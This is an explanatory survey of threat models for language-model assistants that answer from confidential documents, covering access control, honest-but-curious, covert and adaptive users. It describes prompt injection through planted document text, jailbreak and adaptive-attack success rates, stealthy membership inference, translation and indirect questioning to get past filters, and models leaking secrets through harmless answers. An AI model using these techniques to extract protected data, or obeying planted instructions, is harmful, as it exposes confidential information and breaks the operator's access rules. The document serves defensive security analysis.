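# Threat models for language models that answer from confidential documents

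## Language models over confidential documents and the parts of a threat model

Many organisations let staff, clients and inspectors ask questions in ordinary language about a collection of confidential documents, and have a language model write the answers. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages relevant to a question and the model answers from them. Because the documents stay outside the model, an organisation can add or withdraw them without retraining the model. It can also, in principle, decide which documents each person may draw on.

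A threat model for such a system states who the adversary is, what they can do and know, what they want, and what counts as their success. Research on RAG security has mostly focused on outsiders and saboteurs. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on RAG defences. Of these, 47 assume an external attacker who sees only questions and answers, 39 assume a malicious contributor of documents, and only 16 model an authorised user. This leaves little evidence for judging workplace systems, where almost everyone who asks a question has a valid login.

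A hypothetical firm has an assistant that indexes three kinds of document. Monthly payroll totals show what each department costs. A hiring calendar lists the posts each department expects to fill, and when. A restructuring memo names a department that the firm will close and gives the month. Only the board and the head of personnel may open the memo. A team manager with a valid login may open the payroll totals and the calendar but not the memo, and would like to know what the memo says.

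### One question, step by step

Before the manager asks anything, software cuts each document into passages, converts every passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores both in an index. Permission data has to go into the index too, because a later filter can use only what the index holds. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the documentation for a commercial search service, warns of a lag before the service recognises a change in permissions. If the firm removes the manager's access to payroll files at nine in the morning, the assistant may still answer the manager's payroll questions at ten. The documentation also limits the number of permission entries per file to 32 in one type of storage and 1,000 in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing platform. The service may not enforce entries beyond the limit.

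The manager then logs in, which establishes who is asking. Microsoft describes a common arrangement for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works over a company's emails, chats and files. The company's existing multifactor authentication applies, and the assistant fetches only data that the signed-in person has permission to open. The application must still pass the user's identity to the search step, and this can fail. Microsoft acknowledges that two preview versions of its search service in 2025 returned all documents when an application presented its own service key without a token identifying the user. Since November 2025, the service has withheld protected documents in that case. Before the change, a developer who forgot the token could have exposed the memo to the whole staff even though every login worked correctly.

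If the manager asks which departments will still be hiring after June, the system converts the question into an embedding as well, compares it with the stored ones and returns the *k* closest passages. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a retriever R that maps a question *q* and a collection D to a set of passages D_q, and a generator G, the language model, that produces the answer *y* = G(*q*, D_q). The comparison measures closeness in meaning and does not check permissions. The memo may match the question better than the calendar does, because it explains why one department will stop hiring.

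Access control, meaning rules enforced by software outside the model on which documents it may fetch for which person, can keep the memo out at this point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways of doing so:

- The operator can store access attributes with each passage and filter on them during the search. Most document stores support this, but it becomes brittle when policies are complex or change often, because a change touches every passage.
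- The operator can keep restricted documents in a separate store that the manager's searches never reach. This isolates them physically, at the price of duplication.
- The operator can search everything and drop forbidden passages before the model sees them. This is the easiest to build and the weakest, since the store has already served the forbidden passage and a single filter stands between it and the model.

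Liu and colleagues collected measurements that also support checking permissions early. In a 2026 test by Namboothiri, searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries. Budigi and Sirigiri, also in 2026, moved the check into the database engine and cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The starting rates are so far apart that the two tests can hardly have measured the same thing, so they give no reliable estimate of how much checking early helps.

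Next the system assembles the prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the selected passages and the question. A model can take in only so much text, so software also orders the passages and decides what to cut. Once the memo is in the prompt, its secrecy depends largely on the model's sensitivity awareness, which is its ability to apply stated access rules to data in its prompt. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) examines a deployment of this kind, in settings that include a hospital patient portal and a company personnel desk. The operator's written rule is the only defence there, with no filter or access control outside the model.

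An answer can leak a confidential memo by quoting it, paraphrasing it or confirming a guess about it, and a list of cited documents may show its title. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) add in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that rankings, similarity scores and repeated patterns of response may reveal whether a document or topic is in the index, even when the system outputs no raw text. An attacker could use these signals for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document is in the collection. An operator can filter the draft answer and redact secrets before displaying it, but the filter has to recognise a secret however the model words it.

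Last, the system keeps records. Copilot, for instance, stores each exchange in the user's chat history. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, note that logs, conversation histories and cached answers can later expose sensitive text to people with no right to see it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list colliding cache keys, reuse of stale context and shared memory among the ways material crosses between contexts. In the invented firm, the head of personnel might ask one morning about the closure, and the manager might ask a similar question that afternoon. If the system reuses a cached answer, it doesn't apply the search filter to the manager's question. The operator therefore has to check permissions on stored answers as well as on documents.

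Bodea and colleagues found that most proposed remedies for leakage from the stored documents protect personal details from the system's end users, for example by redaction. Much less work deals with confidential material reaching unauthorised people inside the organisation, as in the manager's case.

### What a threat model has to fix

Whether the assistant is safe from this manager depends on assumptions that the firm's analysts have to write down. There are seven of them.

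| Part | What the analysis must state | The team manager |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and entitlements | Which login the person holds and what it opens | One staff login, which opens the payroll totals and the hiring calendar but not the memo |
| View of the system | What the person sees after each question | The answer, the titles of cited documents and any refusal; no similarity scores and no view of the assembled prompt |
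| Prior knowledge | What the person knows before asking | The size and pay of the manager's own team, and office talk about a closure |
| Goal | What the person wants to learn | Which department will close, and in which month |
| Query budget | How many questions the person can ask | 200, or ten each working day for four weeks |
| Rules obeyed | What the person will not do | The manager uses only the chat window, steals no password, plants no document and alters no software |
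| Test of success | What result counts as a breach | Open: text from the memo in an answer, or a well-founded conclusion about the department and month |

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) defines entitlements formally for a service that holds the data of many client organisations, or tenants. Each user *p* has an entitlement E(*p*), the set of tenants whose data *p* may read, and the adversary may hold a valid credential with a small entitlement. For the manager, the equivalent set contains two kinds of document. An analysis should say which permissions it assumes, because those in the software may differ from the ones the firm intended. Oversharing means permissions that let people open more files than anyone intended. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission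 to see, and that security experts think the problem is how much those permissions cover. If someone has saved the restructuring memo in a folder open to all staff, the manager can read it without any attack, and every permission check will pass.

What the manager can see of the system matters because a small addition to the screen can change what the manager learns. Showing the titles of cited documents helps honest users verify an answer, but it also tells the manager that a memo exists. Baig and colleagues assume an adversary who can read everything the service returns to the model-driven program, which may be more than a person at a chat window sees. This is a cautious assumption for a designer, but it would overstate what this manager can do.

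Query budgets in the literature are small. Of the 118 papers in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 51 allow the attacker a single question and 25 model no interactive questioning at all. Only 11 let the attacker ask many questions and adjust them to the replies. Testing a defence with one fixed question cannot establish whether it would withstand 200. The operator also partly controls the budget, since it can cap the number of questions or review the accounts that ask the most.

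The rules that the user obeys determine which attacks the analysis covers. In Baig and colleagues' threat model, the adversary may forge the headers of network requests, but may not forge the identity provider's signatures, obtain database passwords or run code on the server. The manager in the example does none of these things. It remains open whether the manager also avoids loaded wording, such as a false claim to be asking on the board's behalf, and models of the user differ on this.

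Threat models differ most in the attacker's goal and the test of success, and this choice can change whether an answer counts as a serious leak. *ControlNET* (2025) defines an attacker with a legitimate account who sends a sequence of queries to extract as much as possible of another client's protected documents, so its measure of success is volume. By that measure, an answer that reproduced nine tenths of the memo without naming the department would be a grave leak, even though it would lack the one fact the manager wants. A one-word confirmation of the manager's correct guess would reveal that fact but count as a very small leak.

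Baig and colleagues set a different test, which they call scope confinement. For every user *p* and every sequence σ of calls made in that user's session, the rows of data returned must lie within the user's entitlement:

Rows(σ) ⊆ ⋃ Rows(*t*), taken over all tenants *t* in E(*p*).

When the same test is applied to documents, a manager who works out the closure from the payroll totals and the calendar has breached nothing, because the manager was allowed to read every passage returned. The rule in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* is broader in another respect. Under it, another person's data must not be disclosed to the logged-in user, "not even partially, translated, summarised or in another format", so a paraphrase counts as a breach just as a quotation does. Two analysts using these different tests could study the same assistant and the same 200 questions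 and disagree about whether a breach occurred.

### Four adversaries by access and knowledge

Arzanipour and colleagues proposed what is, to their knowledge, the first formal threat model for RAG. They classify adversaries by access to the model and by prior knowledge of its training data or of the document collection. A black-box adversary can only ask questions and observe the outputs, while a white-box adversary can inspect some or all of the internals, such as the retriever's weights or the document embeddings.

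| | No prior knowledge | Some prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| White-box access | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

The Unaware Observer is the weakest of the four adversaries, and the Aware Insider is the strongest. Which of the other two is stronger depends on the adversary's goal and the circumstances. An "insider" here is someone who can see the system's inner workings, whether or not the firm employs them. The team manager is therefore an observer, despite having worked at the firm for years, and counts as aware because they can read two of the three kinds of document directly.

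The scheme is useful for attacks that depend on technical access, such as reconstructing text from stolen embeddings. It fits the manager's case poorly because neither axis covers what a user is allowed to see. The manager and the head of personnel can both be Aware Observers, but an answer that quotes the memo is a breach only when the manager receives it. The paper's definition of a leakage attack has the same problem. Leakage occurs if any part of a sensitive subset of the collection appears in the response, and that subset is the same for every user.

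The axes also omit the number of queries the adversary may make. Arzanipour and colleagues define membership inference with an adversary who submits one query and then guesses, but their leakage attack allows repeated queries. An Aware Observer may carry out either attack, so a reader cannot tell from that label alone whether a defence has to withstand one query or thousands. *ControlNET* partly addresses this by defining a setting in which each client has their own documents and the attacker submits a sequence of queries, though it does not specify the sequence's length.

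### Two meanings of "indirect"

Security writers use the word "indirect" for two threats that have little in common. In one, indirect questioning, the user asks about related matters from which a protected fact can be inferred, without asking for the fact itself. The manager's question about which departments have posts to fill in the autumn is indirect in this sense, though nothing in its wording is improper.

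In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a document that the model will read, and so steers the model instead of the user. Palanisamy and colleagues contrast this with direct injection, in which the user openly tries to override the system's instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' eight-stage workflow, direct injections enter with the user's prompt, and indirect ones enter when the system consults its document store. Their example of indirect injection is a product-review page whose hidden text tells a summarising assistant that the user has authorised a payment to the page's creator. Prompt injection is a current problem for workplace assistants. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on ReLeak, a group of three similar methods for stealing data through Copilot without any click by the victim.

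In the invented firm, a recruiter with permission to edit the hiring calendar could hide an instruction in it. The manager who next consulted the assistant would be the victim, and the attack would run with the manager's permissions. Against this kind of attack, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each retrieved document came from and scanning it for phrases that read like commands. Neither measure would flag the manager's question about autumn posts.

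Some threat models treat text that an adversary types and text that an adversary plants as a single threat. Baig and colleagues let the adversary give the model any text by either route, because their design must hold even if the adversary controls the model completely. This is sensible for a design that never relies on the model. An analysis that does rely on the model has to consider the two separately, because a user with innocent questions and a stranger with hidden commands place different demands on the model.

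### Four models of the same user

Analysts describe a user like the manager in four main ways. The honest-but-curious model assumes a person who follows the rules but tries to learn all they can from what they legitimately receive. The adaptive model assumes a person who chooses each question based on earlier answers and refusals. The inferential model measures success by what the person can infer from all the answers together, whether or not any single answer is forbidden. The fourth model assumes that the language model will disclose everything it can read, so it considers only what access control allows the language model to read and does not estimate the person's skill.

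## The honest-but-curious user

The term "honest-but-curious" comes from secure computation, a branch of cryptography in which parties who do not trust one another compute a joint result from their private inputs. Cryptographers also call an honest-but-curious party semi-honest. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on proofs in this field, explains what it means for a protocol to be secure against a semi-honest party.

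Suppose two department heads want to know whose budget is larger without showing each other the figures. They run a protocol, a fixed set of rules for who sends what to whom, and each gets a one-word result. If a head with a budget of 3 million gets the result "smaller" for their own budget, they learn that the other budget exceeds 3 million. No protocol could prevent this, because it follows from the result. The protocol is secure if its messages reveal nothing beyond what each head can work out from their own budget and the result.

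To answer that, cryptographers look for a simulator, a program that receives only one head's own figure and result and has to forge everything that head would have seen. If no efficient test can tell the forgery from the real thing, the real messages taught the head nothing that the head could not have worked out alone. Formally, let *x* and *y* be the two inputs, let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the prescribed pair of outputs, of which the first party receives *f*₁(*x*, *y*), and let view₁ be the first party's input, random numbers and received messages. The protocol is secure against a semi-honest first party if there is a simulator S₁ such that

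(S₁(*x*, *f*₁(*x*, *y*)), *f*(*x*, *y*)) ≈ (view₁(*x*, *y*), output(*x*, *y*)),

where ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart. A matching condition protects the first party from the second.

A protocol can be secure under the definition even if its result reveals private information. If the two heads compute the sum of their budgets instead, each can subtract their own figure to get the other's.

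Cryptographers define an honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, party in two ways. Both require the party to follow the protocol, but one requires it to use the input it received, while the other lets it substitute another input first. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) points out that a protocol that withstands malicious parties does not always withstand semi-honest parties who must keep their inputs, even though malicious parties may do anything. Such a protocol does withstand semi-honest parties who may change their inputs.

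A party's freedom to choose inputs matters much more when the party can run the computation many times. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) warns that someone who chooses query points adaptively can often invert the function. Suppose a hidden formula multiplies each of ten inputs by a secret weight and adds a secret constant. Eleven valid queries are enough to recover it. Entering ten zeros reveals the constant, and ten more queries, each with a single 1 in a different position among zeros, reveal the weights. A chat user can likewise choose every input and keep asking until reaching the query limit.

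### Following the rules in a conversation

In *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*, Paverd, Martin and Brown divide what an honest-but-curious participant knows into initial knowledge, received messages and deductions. This division fits the team manager in the running example, who already knows one team's pay, receives the assistant's answers and draws conclusions about the restructuring memo.

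The word "protocol" is harder to apply to a chat window. In secure computation, the protocol specifies every message, so everyone can agree on what counts as a deviation. Because a chat window accepts any text, the manager follows the protocol whatever they type. Assuming the manager is honest therefore rules out nothing until the analyst lists what is forbidden.

Asking the same question twice should probably stay off that list, because people repeat themselves when an answer is unclear. But a model's answers vary between runs, so it may answer a question it refused earlier. An analyst who permits repetition therefore has to test the model with repeated questions.

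A user can also translate a question to try to get around the safeguards. A firm with offices in several countries must accept questions in several languages, so a ban on this would have to depend on the user's motive. A reviewer can't tell from a question in Portuguese whether the user finds Portuguese easier or hopes that the safeguards work less well in it.

Paverd and colleagues' adversary cannot send falsified messages, so a manager who claims to be the head of personnel is no longer honest-but-curious. The firm can also check the claim against the login. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025), a benchmark of test questions about an invented company's staff records, defines its categories differently. It counts any request from an employee without the right to the answer as "malicious", however plainly the employee asks, and puts false claims of identity in a separate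 scenario called "lying". By this definition, the manager becomes malicious just by asking which department will close. The choice of category also affects the measurements. One model responded correctly to 35% of the malicious questions but only 14% of the lying ones. A later study with the same benchmark, *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026), also separates malicious requests from adversarial prompts.

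Asking the model to ignore its rules is the hardest case to classify. The request contains no falsehood and the software accepts it like any other text, but it is meant to change how the assistant handles questions, which is about as close as a conversation comes to breaking a protocol. *SD-RAG* (2026) avoids the problem by letting the user submit any prompt and treating every prompt as untrusted. A defence that holds under this assumption also holds against a polite user, but one that fails may still prevent a polite user from learning anything.

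A workable rule for the manager would permit repeating, rewording and translating questions, and forbid false statements about identity or purpose and attempts to change the assistant's instructions. Other analysts could reasonably choose a different rule, but they need to write it down, because the label "honest-but-curious" leaves most of these choices open. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) studies document search that enforces permissions by transforming embeddings with a secret key for each access policy. It describes both the database operator and an enrolled user as honest-but-curious. Yet the user colludes with the operator to obtain matching pairs of original and transformed embeddings for documents that the user may not read, and in one test submits queries that the user constructed and that bypass the trusted server. A few hundred pairs were enough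 to recover original embeddings. This result is useful, but it concerns a powerful attacker, and a firm that relied on the label might think its manager could do the same from a chat window.

### What the model captures

One argument for the honest-but-curious model is that it fits most staff. Paverd and colleagues justify using it for an energy supplier that receives customers' meter readings, arguing that regulation, audits, oversight and concern for reputation limit what the company will do. Employees face comparable limits because they have contracts and want to keep their jobs. This argument rests on incentives rather than observed behaviour, and an assistant weakens it somewhat by removing effort that once deterred curious staff.

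Lindell considers the honest-but-curious model a very weak adversary model, but notes that security against it also rules out inadvertent leakage. An analyst can adapt the simulation idea to the assistant by comparing it with an otherwise identical assistant whose index never contained the memo. If the answers the manager receives would look the same from both, the memo has not leaked. The analyst has to supply this comparison because a chat assistant has no prescribed output *f*(*x*, *y*) to judge its answers against.

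A model can leak confidential information even when the user makes only harmless requests. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks and trained a decoder, a small language model, to infer the number from the responses. They trained it using secrets they had chosen, so they knew the right answers. The decoder recovered two-digit secrets perfectly from two of the models. From Claude Opus 4.6, it recovered 44% of four-digit secrets in full with fixed prompts, and 82% when each prompt depended on the digits already found.

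Fairoze and colleagues attribute this to suppression, in which a model avoids the value it has to protect and so reveals it by its absence. The attack works only if the attacker knows the length of the number and the operator's instruction singles out the protected value. Even then, two of the models never leaked above chance at four digits or more. The secret must also be in the model's prompt, so a filter that kept the memo out would stop the attack. Still, a manager who trained such a decoder at home and asked only harmless questions at work would break none of the rules proposed above. Fairoze and colleagues call this kind of adversary passive. An active adversary, who crafts prompts that make the model encode the secret in its output, would break the rules.

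This threat model also has the advantage of being easy to test. Lindell observes that proofs are simpler for semi-honest adversaries because "we know exactly what the adversary will do". A chat user is less predictable, but a tester can at least write ordinary questions and put them to the system, as Fazlija and colleagues did.

Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, object that semi-honest security is a weak guarantee, suitable only where the parties "essentially trust each other" and have other concerns, such as accidental disclosure. The firm trusts its manager not to steal passwords, but it doesn't trust the manager with the memo, or it would have granted access. A test with well-behaved questions therefore establishes only a minimum. An assistant that fails it could disclose confidential information to anyone on the staff, but a pass doesn't show what a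 less scrupulous manager could obtain.

### Covert adversaries and the chance of being caught

The usual alternative in cryptography is the malicious adversary, who may deviate from the protocol in any way. Protocols that withstand malicious parties exist, but Aumann and Lindell found few that were efficient enough to use. They proposed an intermediate type, the covert adversary, who will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low enough. They had in mind companies and institutions that could not risk the embarrassment of exposure.

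Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the protocol detects cheating. An absolute minimum would not work. A party that cheats in one run out of a hundred gives the others something to detect only 1% of the time, so no protocol could catch it in half of all runs. Aumann and Lindell therefore tie detection to success. Apart from a negligible error,

Pr[the protocol detects cheating] ≥ ε × Pr[cheating succeeds].

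In their protocol, one party prepares an encrypted version of the computation for the other to run, and could cheat by preparing the wrong computation. It must therefore prepare two versions, and the other party opens one at random to check it, which catches a single wrong version with probability ε = 1/2. With ten versions, the other party opens nine, and ε = 9/10.

Aumann and Lindell set two further conditions. The protocol must almost never accuse an honest party, since otherwise a real cheat could blame a technical fault. The protocol itself must also detect the cheating. Aumann and Lindell rejected having the parties look for suspicious patterns in the traffic, because the parties might have no efficient way to recognise them and a cheat who knew the analysis could evade it.

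The definition has three versions. Under the strongest, a cheat who is caught learns nothing, but under the two weaker ones the cheat can still learn the other party's secrets. A filter that blocks a suspicious question and reports it before the assistant answers would resemble the strongest version. If someone reviews the logs only weekly, the manager already knows which department will close by the time anyone objects. Deterrence then depends entirely on the penalty. If the secret is worth *g* to the manager and exposure means a loss of *L*, cheating leaves the manager worse off on average only when ε*L* is greater than *g*. At ε = 0.01, the penalty has to exceed a hundred times the gain.

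An employee whose login appears beside every question most closely resembles a covert adversary. Such an employee is curious, has something to lose and knows that the firm keeps records. But Aumann and Lindell's guarantee applies to a protocol with a known ε, the minimum probability that cheating is detected. A firm that only stores conversations has no such figure, and the definition guarantees nothing if ε is zero.

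Deterrence also works only on conduct that the firm can recognise. A false claim to be the head of personnel stands out in a log, as does a request to ignore the rules. A manager who is afraid of exposure will avoid both and ask about autumn vacancies instead. This is harmless in Aumann and Lindell's setting, because their definition preserves full security against a party whose behaviour looks completely honest. There is no such guarantee with an assistant, since the answers to honest-looking questions may be the ones that leak confidential information. A more effective deterrent therefore makes a covert employee behave more like an honest-but-curious one, and the firm still has to find out what ordinary questions reveal.

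Attackers can deliberately write questions that look ordinary. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a membership-inference attack that does this. The attacker begins each query with a short, natural-sounding description containing key terms from the target document, so that the search step will retrieve the document if it is there. The attacker then adds a question that the system can answer correctly only with that document. To a reviewer, the query looks like one from an employee who knows the subject.

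The volume of innocent questions also makes detection harder. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each ask ten questions a day, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent questions. Reviewers would face about 100 false alarms a day, with perhaps one question from the manager among them. The firm could raise the threshold, which would lower ε, or investigate many innocent people, which would violate the requirement that accusations be reliable.

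### The honest-but-curious provider

Recent papers on language models often apply "honest-but-curious" to the company that runs the model rather than the person asking. In *Whistledown* (2025), the external provider answers prompts correctly but may keep and analyse them. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes that a cloud provider stays honest because customers would lose trust if they detected tampering. That reasoning depends on the chance of detection, so it describes a covert adversary rather than an honest-but-curious one. The same paper also treats the client as honest-but-curious, but the client is curious about the provider's model weights, not about anyone's documents.

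*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. The user owns a private document and keeps it on their own device, where a small model can read it. A larger model in the cloud helps write the answer but sees only what the user approves, such as the question. In one common arrangement, the small model drafts a few words at a time and the cloud model accepts or corrects them, so even rejected drafts reach the cloud. When the researchers hid six-digit codes in documents and asked for them, this arrangement never put a code in an answer, but it sent the whole code to the cloud in 5 of 48 sessions.

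Their alternative, ADLER, reverses the order. The cloud proposes a continuation, the user's device chooses each word, and at the first disagreement the device sends back only the answer so far. The cloud's transcript of the exchange, T, then depends only on the approved material V, the cloud's own randomness R and the finished answer Y. Given these, T carries no further information about the private document X, so I(X; T | V, R, Y) = 0.

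The answer can still reveal information from the document, so the device keeps a "leakage ledger" that tracks how far the document has moved the wording away from what the cloud's replies alone would have produced. The ledger counts in nats, a unit of information. Each answer has a budget, and the device stops drawing on the document when that budget runs out. A random six-digit code carries about 13.8 nats. A budget of 4 nats caps the cloud's chance of guessing the code at 34%, but budgets add up across answers, and after four such answers the bound no longer protects the code. Tight budgets also reduce accuracy. On arithmetic problems with hidden numbers, ADLER raised a small model's accuracy from 41% to 83% without a budget, while budgets of 16 nats or less left it near that of the cloud model working without the numbers.

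None of this restrains a curious user, because the user receives the answer and already holds the document. ADLER's answer contained the code in 46 of 48 sessions when the question asked for it and there was no budget. That is correct behaviour when the document's owner is asking, but it would be a breach if the document were the restructuring memo and the manager were asking.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Without Telling*, hide the user's purpose from the cloud model. Their system, PriCon, runs on a device they assume is trustworthy. It rewrites a task as a different story whose answer can be translated back into a solution to the original. For example, a health authority that needs to share scarce medical supplies among hospitals might send the cloud model a problem about sharing processors among computing jobs. Across 100 tasks, the model's best guess at the real purpose was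 almost never right, but it was right 93–99% of the time when the device removed only names and figures. Here PriCon would protect the manager, and if the firm's only log were the provider's, it would hide the manager's purpose from the firm as well.

A security result for a curious provider does not carry over to a curious employee, because the provider sees traffic and should not learn what the documents contain, whereas the employee is supposed to receive answers drawn from some of them. Some papers set separate assumptions for each party. *P²RAG* (2026) assumes two semi-honest servers and malicious users. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) assumes a document owner who is honest-but-curious about what users ask, and it includes a guarantee against a malicious user unlocking more than *k* documents. That guarantee does not limit what the user can work out from the documents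 they open.

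## The user who adapts questions to the answers

If the assistant refuses the team manager's first question about the restructuring memo, the manager can use the refusal to choose the next question. A refusal that mentions restricted personnel files, for instance, confirms that such files exist. Supporters of the adaptive model argue that anyone who lets users question a system freely must judge it against a user who learns from every answer and refusal, and who may also know how the defence works.

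Writers use "adaptive" for two separate abilities: learning from answers and knowing the defence. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of defences for model-driven software agents, points out that machine-learning researchers use the word for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. Adaptive querying refers only to the repeated interaction. The manager can do it without knowing anything about the firm's filters, whereas a colleague who helped configure them might need only one question.

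Fairoze and colleagues, who recovered secret numbers from harmless answers, model the interaction as a game. A model M holds a context *c* that contains the secret. In each of *k* rounds, the attacker picks a prompt *p*ᵢ from a set P of allowed prompts and receives a response *r*ᵢ drawn at random from M(*p*ᵢ, *c*). The attacker then guesses whether a statement φ about the context is true, and wins if the guess equals φ(*c*). For the manager, *k* is 200 and φ might be "the memo names the logistics department". A static attacker fixes every prompt in advance, while an adaptive one may choose *p*ᵢ after reading *r*₁ to *r*ᵢ₋₁. An adaptive user can still be honest-but-curious, because P contains only the questions the user is willing to ask.

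### What fixed tests miss

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, which takes little effort and is easy to repeat. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Some target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules, and others target prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, which trains the model to resist injected commands, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96% with tuned attacks.

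Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the system's design, a principle dating from Kerckhoffs in 1883. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) applies this principle to language models, holding that only tests with an attacker who knows the defence can support a claim of robustness. Nasr and colleagues' results for MELON, a defence that runs the model twice to detect commands hidden in documents, suggest that this knowledge helps a persistent attacker but is often unnecessary. Their automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it.

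These rates do not predict what the manager could achieve, because the attackers had large computing resources and, in some tests, saw a detector's confidence score, which a chat window would not show. They were also mostly trying to get harmful text or control of an agent, not a confidential fact. Still, the results show that a near-zero rate on a fixed list is weak evidence that a persistent person would fail.

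Failed adaptive attacks are better evidence, but they still have limits. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts against an AI assistant failed, and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were independent and alike, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of another such attempt below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but that bound would not apply to an approach nobody tried.

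The reason an attack failed also matters. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares defences that let no attack through, even when the attacker adapted or had white-box access. One relied on the model's refusals. With another, attackers got the model to propose the harmful action in 83.3% of cases, but enforcement blocked it every time. A new wording might overcome the refusals but would not by itself defeat the enforcement.

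### Why another attempt might succeed

Repeating a refused question can work because a model chooses its words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures, which control how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got a refusal in some runs and a partial or full answer in others. In one model, these mixed responses clustered where the rule was vague. They occurred for 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text and none of the 15 about self-harm. A firm that tells its assistant to be careful with "sensitive personnel matters" may therefore get less consistent refusals than one that defines the term.

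An answer after several refusals may not be a leak. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests, checking only for refusal phrases gave an apparent success rate of 100%. The rate fell to 50% when another model judged the content. Similarly, an assistant that stops refusing the manager may invent a department.

Rewording or translating a question may exploit uneven training. According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), developers usually train and test safety behaviour first in English, so refusals can be less reliable in languages with little training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that a model refuses fewer harmful requests in such languages even though its internal activity still distinguishes them, so the weakness is in acting on that distinction.

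This explanation now applies less to the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test in ten languages on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between languages with a lot of training data and those with little was within 1%. Mixing languages inside one prompt also made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini, which refused 97.4–99.5% of requests in each of the nine arrangements tested in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026). These tests used harmful requests, and refusing those is a different task from keeping a secret that an operator put in the prompt.

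Translation can defeat a keyword filter even when the model handles the other language well. A filter that blocks answers containing "logistics" and "closure" will miss the same sentence in Spanish or a paraphrase about winding down the warehouse team. The operator can add more words to the list, but the filter will then block more answers to honest questions about logistics.

Indirect questioning works because people often write rules that name a secret but not the related facts that could reveal it. For example, an assistant told never to disclose which department will close can obey and still discuss a hiring calendar from which that department's posts are missing. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes an attacker who breaks a forbidden question into harmless ones and infers the answer without a jailbreak.

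### What repetition adds

Suppose that each attempt reveals a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 1%, this gives a 63% chance of at least one leak after 100 attempts and an 87% chance after the manager's 200. A leak rate that looks negligible in a test with one question per secret can therefore be serious.

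The calculation changes if the 1% is an average over secrets that leak at different rates. Suppose one secret in ten leaks 10% of the time and the rest never leak. A test with one question per secret would still find an average of 1%, but repeating questions would soon stop helping the attacker.

| Attempts per secret | Every secret leaks 1% of the time | One secret in ten leaks 10% of the time, the rest never |
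|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of secrets exposed | 1% of secrets exposed |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 10% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of unevenness in data on mathematical problems and jailbreaks. For any single item, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance across all items fell much more slowly, because a small share of items had extremely low success rates.

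Published figures for prompt injection show the same gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Both models are now several releases old, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how success rates grow with repeated attempts.

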